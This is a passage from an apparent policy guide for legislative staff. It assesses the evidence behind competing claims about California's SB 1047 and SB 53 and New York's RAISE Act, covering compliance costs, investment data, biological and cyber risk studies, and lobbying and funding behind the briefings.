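| $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company for the same rule | An executive's estimate, given to a trade publication | The head of a crypto payments company, quoted by Rinehart |

Briefings sometimes attach much larger figures to "AI regulation". Rinehart's article also puts the cost of California's new privacy rules in the billions, but those rules could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses. The official estimate for a risk assessment under them was only 120 hours per business. A frontier AI bill covers perhaps a dozen companies, so a consultant should check how many businesses a total covers.

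### Counting the patchwork

Opponents also argued that each new state law adds to a "patchwork" that companies can't afford to follow. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* described "50 different sets of rules" and said that complying with them had become a "complete barrier to entry" for startups. Opponents usually point to the number of bills as evidence. A Lawfare article in favour of federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones, cited 1,000 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. S&P Global, using figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures, put the count at about 1,370 by July 2025, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) put it at more than 1,500 for 2026.

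Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through the bills behind the 1,000 figure. In *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*, he found that about 40 percent didn't really concern AI. About 90 percent of the rest imposed no specific requirements on developers, and roughly 80 percent of state bills never become law. Out of 1,000 bills, that leaves

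1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 12 new laws that require something of AI developers.

Adler estimated that at most 40 or so proposed bills a year mattered to frontier development, and that most of these would fail. Adler favours safety rules, but Dean Ball, who had argued against SB 1047, reached a similar view while working in the White House. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), he said that only a few dozen of the proposed bills were substantive regulation.

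Counts of enacted laws need the same care. Goodwin cites a Stanford report that found 150 AI-related laws passed in 2025, while the Institute for Family Studies analysed 276 enacted bills. The institute's list includes bans on AI-generated images of child abuse and state budgets that fund AI research. A frontier developer might have to comply with some of these laws, but research funding doesn't burden anyone.

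Far fewer state measures target frontier developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and finds that they share their main priorities. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, a review by the startup lobby Engine, adds one in Connecticut. Its title identifies chatbots, children and high-risk uses as the focus of the year's state activity. Chatbot makers may have good reason to complain about a patchwork of state laws, but that is a weak argument against a bill on frontier models.

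Staff can check whether the two best-known of those laws conflict by comparing their texts. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the main differences. California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. New York also requires developers to register and allows penalties of $3 million for repeat violations, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. These differences add some cost, but a developer can obey both laws by meeting New York's deadline everywhere and filing some extra paperwork.

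The differences could grow, because New York's regulator can write further rules. This is a better argument for one national standard than the number of bills. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, issued after Hochul signed the law, the American Innovators Network welcomed her amendments but still objected to a patchwork "for small developers to navigate". Small developers will seldom have to deal with this part of the patchwork, because many of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to ZwillGen, a law firm.

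### Investment and relocation since the laws passed

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so California now has some evidence of what happens under a frontier AI law. That evidence doesn't apply to SB 1047, which never took effect. ZwillGen points out that SB 53 leaves out many of the earlier bill's stricter duties, including outside audits and the shutdown requirement. An opponent could reasonably say that companies stayed because the Legislature dropped the provisions that would have driven them out.

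Axios published California's share of American venture investment up to 2025, using data from PitchBook, a research firm. The last row of the table uses PitchBook figures from *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The firm reported that Californian companies had raised about $366 billion so far in 2026, more than three times as much as companies in the other 49 states combined.

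| Period | Share of US venture dollars | Share of US venture deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 47.2% | 32.5% |
| 2023 | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| 2024 | 54.2% | 31.7% |
| 2025 | 62% | 31.5% |
| 2026, to August | Over 75% | Not reported |

Money has clearly not left the state, but the dollar figures mostly reflect where a few giant companies are based. In PitchBook and the NVCA's *Venture Monitor*, Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026) counted $412.7 billion of American venture investment in the first half of 2026, 86 percent of it in AI. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5 percent of the total. All the smaller deals came to $51.4 billion, less than the $65 billion Anthropic raised in a single round.

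If Californian startups had received a third of the money in those smaller deals, and SB 53 had driven away a tenth of that share, the state would have lost about $1.7 billion, less than half a percent of the $366 billion. A loss of that size would matter to the startups but would be hard to notice in the totals. California's share of deals is a better measure for small companies because it counts every deal equally. It barely changed in 2025, but SB 53 did not take effect until the following January, so the 2026 figure will be the first that can test the prediction.

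An opponent of SB 53 could wrongly cite later funding figures as evidence that money was leaving California for Washington State. Bishop (2026) reports in *Rocket fuel* that American venture funding fell by 40 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while startups around Seattle raised a record $3.5 billion. But the fall was in the national total, and Seattle's largest rounds included those of Stoke Space, which builds rockets, and Helion, which works on nuclear fusion, neither of which is a frontier AI developer.

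The large developers haven't moved either. Stanford and colleagues still listed Anthropic and OpenAI in San Francisco at the end of June 2026. Encina counted 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies in California in 2024, and *AI and California's Future*, a February 2026 briefing from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, gives 33 of the top 50. The later count may date from before SB 53 took effect, and a change of one company isn't meaningful, but the opponents' own measure hasn't fallen. If a developer does leave, staff should ask why before blaming the law. Axios reported that prominent Californian investors were complaining about taxes and the state's finances, which could also persuade a company to go.

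There seems to be no public case of a developer withholding a model from California because of SB 53, and no large developer appears to have published its costs under the law. Companies have little reason to announce a modest cost, so their silence is only weak evidence that the cost is low. Anthropic and OpenAI have both filed to sell shares to the public, and their filings are a good place to look for compliance costs because companies going public must tell investors about expenses large enough to affect their business.

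There is even less evidence from New York, because the RAISE Act is not yet in force. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. Companies that expect the law to hurt them might leave before it takes effect, so the 2026 figures are still relevant. By July, California companies had raised about ten times as much venture capital as New York companies, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised on the Drudge Retort (2026), a news forum. The gap is mainly due to Anthropic and OpenAI being based in California. New York's share of American venture deals, which was 13.3 percent in 2025 and the second-highest of any state, is a better baseline for checking the investors' forecast about startups.

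## Checking the safety advocates' claims about risk

SB 1047's author and sponsors also sent lawmakers unreviewed claims. A consultant can check these the same way as the industry's, by finding each claim's source and checking whether it supports the wording. Supporters relied mainly on four claims.

| Claim | Who made it | Support offered in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The next generation of models might help people make mass-casualty weapons or attack infrastructure | Wiener and the sponsors | Expert opinion, company documents, news reports, early studies |
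| Existing models already showed warning signs | Wiener, the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice | Unnamed safety tests, a statement by METR |
| Developers already did what the bill asked | Wiener and the sponsors | Voluntary commitments |
| Startups would have no new duties | Wiener, Encode Justice | The bill's thresholds |

### Warning signs

At the hearing on 18 June 2024, Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action said the next generation of models might be able to "wipe out the electric grid" of California or cause another pandemic. According to CalMatters' transcript, he added that current models posed no such risk. He gave no source for either statement.

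Wiener had made a more careful argument in the spring. He wrote that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing used to train it, but that its performance on any one task is harder to predict. He said developers and independent auditors had run safety tests and found "warning signs" that much larger models might have hazardous capabilities, though existing models did not. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff printed this argument in their analysis, but neither they nor Wiener identified the tests.

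The Center for AI Safety did name a source, METR, which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The center's letter quoted METR as saying that developers of more capable systems now needed to check whether those systems could replicate on their own or cause a catastrophe, because "it's no longer obvious that they won't be able to". This is a good argument for requiring tests, since testing makes sense even if nobody knows what it will find. It is weaker support for a forecast that the models will be dangerous.

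Staff could have asked METR what it had found. Painter, its policy director, was at the June hearing to answer technical questions, but the only member who questioned him asked how long testing took and what it involved.

By August Wiener was calling the risks "well-documented", and the footnotes to his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* give his sources. He quoted Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, from a newspaper opinion column. For his statement that models were approaching a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons, he cited a Bloomberg feature. He also cited OpenAI's report on its own tests of GPT-4, congressional testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and federal guidance that listed such weapons as an area of concern.

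These sources show that well-placed people were worried, including people with products to sell. None of them is a controlled comparison of what people can do with and without a model. "Widely acknowledged" would have been a fairer description than "well-documented".

Encode Justice made the boldest claim. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the House Democrats who opposed the bill, Gandhi wrote that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical" because AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". He was probably referring to *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), which describes a one-hour class in which three groups of students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might obtain a virus capable of causing a pandemic. The researchers found the answers worrying enough to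 publish, but called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and not a rigorous experiment. They also thought it unlikely that any of the accessible viruses discussed would cause a pandemic, even if released on purpose.

The class had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the chatbots were more useful than a search engine. Researchers who did compare people with and without GPT-4 found no statistically significant effect, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Their groups were small, so they could have missed a real effect. But a consultant who saw only Gandhi's letter wouldn't have known about this result.

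Gandhi had better support for his statement that researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with "rudimentary web-hacking capabilities". It matches *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), a preprint that tested models equipped with a web browser and some documents to read. GPT-4 exploited 11 of 15 test vulnerabilities within five attempts, without being told what they were, while the older GPT-3.5 exploited one. Such a jump between generations is the kind of warning sign Wiener had described in the spring, although breaking into a test website falls far short of causing $500 million of damage to a power grid.

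### What developers had already promised

Supporters said companies had no reason to object to the bill, since they already followed its main requirements. Senate staff agreed and quoted commitments that seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made to the White House in July 2023. The companies had promised to test models before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. Several made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

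These commitments are good evidence that the companies considered testing and security feasible. But the commitments staff listed omit the bill's requirements for a shutdown capability and an annual certificate, its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and its penalties. At the June hearing, Wiener nevertheless said of the bill, "It's asking for a safety evaluation", and told members that a developer who had done the evaluation was protected from a lawsuit. The committee's amendments also required reasonable safeguards, so a company that tested its model, found a serious danger and released it anyway could still have been sued.

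Encode Justice wrote of "best practices already in use by leading companies", but the companies' promises didn't prove that they followed these practices, and most of the evidence came from the companies themselves. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress that his company spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff more accurately described the practices as procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

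Wiener argued that the bill was needed even if the companies were already doing all this, because nobody knew who would run them in five years or what pressure they would face to make a profit. Kagan added that voluntary promises put the companies that keep them at a disadvantage, because their rivals can move faster. Both arguments are plausible, and neither depends on whether the companies were keeping their promises in 2024.

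### The startup claim, from the other side

In the spring, Wiener told Senate staff that most AI startups, and everyone who built applications on AI models, "would have zero new duties". This was roughly true of duties to the state. But the March text required the developer of a covered model to place "reasonable requirements" on anyone who built a derivative of it. A startup that modified such a model could therefore have faced new contract terms, even though the bill didn't regulate the startup directly.

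Encode Justice wrote in its letter that models above the threshold "would cost at least $100 million to develop". In April this was an estimate of cost, because the bill had no minimum cost until June. The Assembly analysis reprinted the sentence after the minimum was added, and by then it described the bill fairly well for new models.

On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million. This repeated Wiener's mistake about fine-tuning, five days after Andreessen Horowitz had pointed it out. Three of the four signatories are eminent computer scientists and the fourth is a law professor, but their standing doesn't support the claim, because anyone can check it by reading the definition. Wiener corrected himself four days later, though only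 in brackets, by adding "derivative models that have been overhauled at significant expense".

### How staff used open letters and endorsements

The Chamber of Progress told Senate staff that the bill forced developers to guard against "imagined threats" with "no basis in reality". Staff answered that this contradicted what industry leaders and leading academics had said publicly. They cited the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and quoted endorsements of the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

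This was enough to answer such an extreme claim. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the statement, so a trade association needed some evidence to call the risk imaginary. Staff could also have quoted the bill's short list of critical harms to answer the Chamber's complaint that developers would have to prevent "every conceivable harm."

The analysis made the expert support look more independent of the bill's backers than it was. The Center for AI Safety had organised the extinction statement, and its advocacy arm was sponsoring the bill. Staff also quoted at length from a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute had published that letter, and it too was a registered supporter. Both organisations' names are in the analysis, but staff didn't connect them with the sponsorship when they used the letters as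 evidence. The signatures were genuine, whoever had collected them. (For the funding of safety groups, see "Finding out who is behind a briefing".)

Assembly staff gave an open letter even more prominence. Their analysis begins with three paragraphs from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in which current and former employees of AI companies described risks ranging from greater inequality to human extinction. On the next page, staff called the amended bill a strong framework for oversight "in the face of" the most extreme of those risks, loss of control and extinction. Wiener described the bill's purpose differently in August, when he told Lofgren that existential risks of the "Terminator" kind were "not the focus of this legislation".

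The employees' letter was better evidence for the bill's whistleblower protections than for the risk of extinction. Its signatories wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and asked the companies to be more open about risks. Employees can observe firsthand how their own company treats people who raise concerns, but on extinction they could only offer a forecast, as anyone else could.

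Staff were much more cautious later in the same document. On page 15 they asked whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm and answered, "Possible, but unlikely". They added that models above the bill's threshold might prove "completely harmless", in which case the threshold should change. They also warned that the leaked GPT-4 figures might be unreliable. Staff would have served members better by writing the opening pages with the same care.

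#### What an endorsement can establish

Hinton and Bengio understand how AI models learn and how quickly they have improved. Their concern is a good reason for a legislator to take a risk seriously and look for further evidence, but it doesn't establish how likely the risk is. Their views also carry less weight on questions outside their field, such as how hard it is to grow a virus or whether a new state office could supervise OpenAI. This applies to Hinton's description of SB 1047 as "a very sensible approach", which is a judgment about regulation.

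Both sides can also cite eminent experts. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li. Staff can't settle such a disagreement by comparing awards, but they can ask each expert which fact would change their mind. People who agree about the risk may still disagree about the bill. Amodei had signed the extinction statement, but Anthropic still wanted substantial amendments to the bill before it would support it.

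In their August letter, the four professors called the risks "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary. They argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should have no objection to being held accountable for them. That doesn't follow, because a company has to pay for audits, paperwork and legal advice whether or not the danger is real. The professors did make one forecast that staff could check later, which was that rejecting the bill would look like a mistake "within a year", once more capable models came out.

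### The objection that the evidence was thin

Zoe Lofgren made the best-informed version of this objection in her 7 August letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee's Democrats. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, whereas discrimination and misinformation were already doing harm. On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo told Assembly speaker Robert Rivas that there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law.

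This was a fair description of the published research. It was less convincing as an argument against the bill, which covered models that nobody had built yet and that therefore couldn't have harmed anyone. The relevant evidence was about what existing models could do and how quickly they were improving, and Lofgren wrote little about either in her letters.

Her sources were no stronger than the supporters'. She cited a preprint on open models for the statement about mass casualties. The letter to Rivas cited a workshop paper and a preprint that questions whether models acquire new abilities suddenly. If abilities grow steadily, developers can more easily predict a dangerous one, but larger models may still acquire it. Lofgren and Eshoo also relied on expert opinion, citing one witness's congressional testimony and their own committee staff's advice.

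The bill's critics had a better argument about testing. Lofgren wrote that developers had no standard evaluations to confirm that a model might cause a critical harm. Some of the bill's supporters had said similar things. The Future of Life Institute told Senate staff that the $500 million damage threshold would be "extremely challenging" to assess in early testing, and Painter told the Assembly committee that there were still many different ways to run the tests. Gandhi answered that society shouldn't wait for perfect information, and correctly noted that federal guidance on managing such risks had come out in July, although the document Wiener cited was still a draft.

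Lofgren and Eshoo also proposed controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons as an alternative. A terrorist with perfect instructions still needs materials and equipment, so these controls could work whichever model the instructions came from. But they would do nothing about cyberattacks, which require only a computer.

#### "What do you think the harm is in waiting?"

At the June hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin noted that many opponents thought the bill premature and asked Wiener about this. He replied that lawmakers had waited on data privacy and social media and were now dealing with the damage. He said there was always a balance to strike, and that a light-touch bill did so.

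His examples show that regulating late can be damaging when a harm occurs, but they aren't evidence that this harm will occur. He could have given a more specific answer, because staff had already quoted the Center for a New American Security's argument that powerful models spread quickly once they exist. Testers also need time to develop reliable methods. Opponents could have said what they expected to learn by waiting and who would do the research.

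Irwin also asked the opponents what would happen if the bill slowed development, and neither of their main witnesses offered any evidence.

Bauer-Kahan said nobody had come to her with objections to the definition of critical harm. This shows that the two sides agreed on how bad such harms would be. They disagreed about how likely the harms were and whether the bill would prevent them.

House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) quotes Lofgren saying that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data". Researchers have collected much more empirical data on AI risk since then.

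### What later evidence shows about biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best experiment so far, which took place in a laboratory between June and August 2025. It involved 153 people with little laboratory experience. About half had access to leading AI models, while the rest had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

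Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further through most of the procedures, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered participants, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

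The results are very different for tasks done on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours for difficult written and programming problems in biology. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Almost 90 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so people with more practice might do better still.

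Together the two studies suggest that models now provide much of the knowledge that a novice lacks but little of the practical skill. This supports Lofgren's emphasis on physical controls and the sponsors' view that the next generation of models would be more useful to someone planning an attack, though Gandhi's claim about acquiring weapons goes further than the evidence. Both studies tested novices using models from 2025, which developers have since surpassed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

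The professors' forecast has proved fairly accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that by the summer of 2025, Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, partly because its own trials had found that the model gave novices notable help with planning to acquire biological weapons. The trials were small, and the precaution doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. But after testing it for one of the harms named in SB 1047, the developer could no longer dismiss the risk.

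Lofgren's complaint about immature testing has also held up. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* still lists the lack of well-defined criteria among the weaknesses of earlier studies. In November 2026 the developer Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes a small trial of how well its model helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and covered a single virus, and its results were not statistically significant, as the company acknowledged. Reflection also compared its model with another AI model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet alone. That comparison can show whether the new model adds to the existing danger, but not how large the danger has become.

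### What later evidence shows about cyberattacks and autonomy

The claim about cyberattacks has held up better. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. This was one company's account of the misuse of its own service, but it described real intrusions, which is much stronger evidence than anyone could have shown a legislator in 2024.

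Models have also become much better at working without supervision, which matters both for hacking and for Wiener's concern about models acting on their own. METR rates the software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human programmer. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the figure rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, a 45-fold increase. This does not measure whether a model would do something dangerous, but it does show that the sponsors were right to expect the next models to be far more capable than those the committees were discussing.

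No one appears to have publicly attributed mass casualties or $500 million of damage to infrastructure to an AI model. Kagan's warning about the electric grid therefore remains a forecast, and so does his warning about a pandemic. Researchers can't ethically test the whole path from a chatbot's answer to a working weapon, so evidence on that question will probably stay indirect. (For the expert report that California commissioned on frontier AI, see "What the rival claims changed: amendments, a veto and later bills".)

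No one can test whether SB 1047 would have reduced these risks, because it never took effect. Lofgren and Eshoo predicted that it would do little to stop malicious people from building weapons, because such people could download a model released in another state. The bill's supporters expected its tests and safeguards to catch dangerous models before release. That depends on how good the tests are, and developers are still working on them.

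## Finding out who is behind a briefing

In June 2025, New York legislators received a memo opposing the RAISE Act from the American Innovators Network, a two-month-old group whose name gave little indication of who funded it. A consultant can learn a good deal about such a group from public records, but usually needs to check several kinds because each has gaps.

| Record | What it shows | What it usually leaves out |
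|---|---|---|
| Lobbying registrations and reports | Clients, lobbying firms, fees and often the bills | Spending on each bill, private conversations |
| Member and partner lists | Who lends a coalition its name | Who pays, and who approved a particular letter |
| Investment portfolios | Companies a venture firm has backed | The size of each stake, individuals' holdings, companies that haven't launched |
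| Advertising libraries | The advertiser, the advertisement, rough spending | The advertiser's own funders |
| Campaign-finance filings | Donors to political committees and what the committees spend | Donors to nonprofits that pass money on |
| Filings to investors | Laws a company thinks could hurt its business | Whether the company is lobbying against them |

California's Secretary of State publishes lobbying reports in a database called Cal-Access. Employers of lobbyists list the bills they lobbied on but don't report how much they spent on each. New York also publishes the agreements between lobbying firms and their clients, and requires some heavy spenders to name their larger contributors.

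Neither state's reports would show a phone call between friends. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, wrote that the investor Ron Conway "apparently lobbied against the bill". This is only an allegation, because the blog's account came from anonymous supporters of the bill. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. A consultant could find the donation in campaign filings but has no way to look up a conversation.

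Companies' filings to investors are easy to overlook, but they can show that a company has an interest in a bill. The American Prospect reported that SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, names the RAISE Act as a business risk in its filings. Lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in these documents, so the entry doesn't show how large SpaceX's interest is.

### The American Innovators Network in New York

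In its launch statement, the American Innovators Network named five partners: Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and the startups Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. A later list of partners also includes Scale AI, a large supplier of training data. Axios (2025) reported that the network's executive director, Vanessa Day, came from the consulting firm Targeted Victory and had advised Paul Ryan, a former speaker of the US House.

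The network said it spoke for "Little Tech", and in the same statement Y Combinator's head of public policy said that "six or so huge companies" shouldn't dictate policy. "Little Tech" is a fair description of the three startups, but Andreessen Horowitz had more than $35 billion in committed capital. A legislator who pictured a few founders writing on their own behalf would have been mistaken.

When the network sent the memo, it planned to spend six figures or more on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. Four months later, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported the network's spending. State records showed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for the year. Google's advertising records showed almost $60,000 spent on ads against the RAISE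 Act, and those ads appeared more than 6 million times. The network had also spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook ads, which appeared about 2 million times.

Each appearance of an advertisement cost about one cent on Google and about three on Facebook. One person may see the same advertisement many times, so the 6 million appearances don't mean that 6 million New Yorkers saw one. The lobbying and advertising totals may overlap, since a lobbying contract can include advertising. Transformer gave a combined figure of at least $300,000, which is lower than the sum of the two. The network also advertised on X, which publishes no spending data, so the advertising total may be too low.

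The most useful document for a consultant is the network's agreement with the lobbying firm J Strategies. Under the agreement, the firm would find people willing to speak up for "responsible AI" and would use petitions, local outreach and social media to build public support. The contract's term for this work is "hyperlocal activation services". Some of the Facebook advertisements gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. The network marked its petition page "Paid for by American Innovators Network", which identifies the organiser but not the venture firms behind it.

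An office that receives a few hundred such letters learns that a paid campaign reached a few hundred people who were willing to click. Those people may well mean what they sent. Supporters of the bills recruit in much the same way. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, for example, paid for a page asking visitors to contact their legislators in support of SB 1047. Staff can group identical letters and spend their time on the ones in which a constituent describes her own business.

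Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, told Transformer that he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies and some had given "very substantive engagement". He complained that Californian venture capital groups had chosen not to send marked-up text and then spent money to defeat the bill. By August the two firms were backing a campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Bores has an obvious interest in this account, but staff could have checked it by asking the firms for any wording they had proposed.

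### How many judgments a coalition letter represents

On 6 September 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in a letter that lists 14 organisations. Ronak Daylami, who had testified against the bill in June, was the only person to sign it, "on behalf of" all 14. Much of the wording comes from the Chamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which the coalition had sent to Assembly members two weeks earlier. Both documents contain the same analogy, word for word, about making the designer of an engine guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car with it.

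Eight organisations had sent Newsom a separate letter on 27 August. Two of the signatories published it, R Street Institute as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) and NetChoice (2024) on its own site. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both this letter and CalChamber's, which had 14 signatories, so the 22 names belong to 21 organisations. NVCA, which signed CalChamber's letter, also wrote its own.

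A consultant who collected all this would have five documents from 21 organisations but only three distinct texts, and even those are not fully independent. In the August letter, the eight signatories say that many Californian technologists opposed the bill, and cite an analysis by Context Fund, which is one of the eight. They also quote the letter from eight House Democrats, while CalChamber quotes Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. According to an account that Astral Codex Ten reprinted, the House Democrats and Pelosi had both relied on Fei-Fei Li's essay. The apparent agreement between business groups, think tanks and members of Congress therefore comes partly from a single essay.

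According to the same account, Li had founded an AI startup with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, and neither her essay nor the congressional statements mentioned the investment. Readers should have been told about it, but it has no bearing on whether she read the shutdown clause correctly.

A signature shows that an organisation was willing to oppose the bill in public, which matters to anyone counting votes, but not that anyone there had studied the text. Staff can check by asking each signatory to name a clause that would affect its members and give an example. The California Land Title Association, which is on CalChamber's list, would probably struggle to do so.

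More than 140 companies signed Y Combinator's letter on SB 1047, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Founders know their own companies well, so their answers about how much they had spent on their largest training run would have been more useful than their signatures. Lists of a bill's supporters need the same scrutiny. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a coalition of 55 organisations, with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools, backed the RAISE Act. Few of these groups are likely to have independently analysed a bill on frontier models.

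#### The AI Alliance's universities

University names carry particular weight because readers expect universities to have no commercial stake. The AI Alliance's members include New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth and Carnegie Mellon, along with Meta, IBM, Intel and Oracle. From 23 November 2025, the Alliance ran advertisements on Meta's platforms warning that the RAISE Act would "stifle job growth". Field (2025) used Meta's ad library to estimate, in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, that the advertisements cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people.

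Field asked the universities whether they knew they were part of this campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it sent no comment before she published. Their silence doesn't show whether they agreed with the advertisements, objected to them or had never heard of them. The alliance is a nonprofit that works with a trade association, and its member list doesn't show who paid for the advertisements or approved them. A New York consultant could have asked Cornell's government relations office whether it had a position on the bill. Without an answer, the safest assumption is that Cornell had joined a research coalition and had not taken a position on the bill.

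### Interests on every side

Large developers had different interests in SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, xAI supported it, and Anthropic asked for amendments and moved towards support after Wiener adopted some of them. Some opponents had called the bill a plan by the biggest AI companies to shut out competitors. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that this claim was hard to believe once three of those companies opposed the bill, though Anthropic or xAI could still have hoped to gain.

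Andreessen Horowitz disclosed to Wiener in August 2024 that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, which it said gave it "keen insight" into the technology. The investments give the firm knowledge that a consultant lacks, but also a reason to resist anything that might lower the value of those companies. The number doesn't show how many of them the bill would have covered, though staff could have asked. Venture firms usually name the companies they back on their websites, but seldom give the size of their stakes.

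Safety groups mostly depend on donors. *California’s Controversial AI Bill* (Friedman) reports that the Center for AI Safety had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. A foundation doesn't earn a return if a bill passes, but it tends to fund people who share its view of the risk, and a group that changed its mind might lose its grants. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI went further, alleging that some safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaires (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). The groups called this an attempt to intimidate them.

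Friedman's article of 17 July 2024 also made a more specific allegation, that Dan Hendrycks could profit from a law he was promoting. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was sponsoring SB 1047. The bill required developers to test their models and hire outside auditors. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sold tools to test and protect AI models and had launched publicly the day before the article came out.

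Hendrycks answered that the audits would check whether a company had done what it promised, as an accounting firm might, and that Gray Swan didn't plan to offer them. Friedman replied that auditors would still need data from tools like Gray Swan's. This was a fair point, since the duty to test could have raised demand for such tools even if Gray Swan never audited anyone. On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) said it took no position on the bill and that its business didn't depend on it. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) also reported his decision. Astral Codex Ten, a friendly source, valued the stake at about $20 million.

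Hendrycks's sale of his stake removed any later incentive, but it doesn't show what influenced him while the sponsors were advising on the text. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, said that Wiener and his staff had made the final decisions. Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan launched, so members would have had trouble finding the company in the records. They could have asked each witness directly whether they owned part of any business that the bill might help or hurt.

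### From briefings to elections

In August 2025 some of the same investors also began spending on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with $100 million to spend for or against national and state candidates (Fortune, 2025). A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. A rival network, Public First, which supports stricter rules, followed within months.

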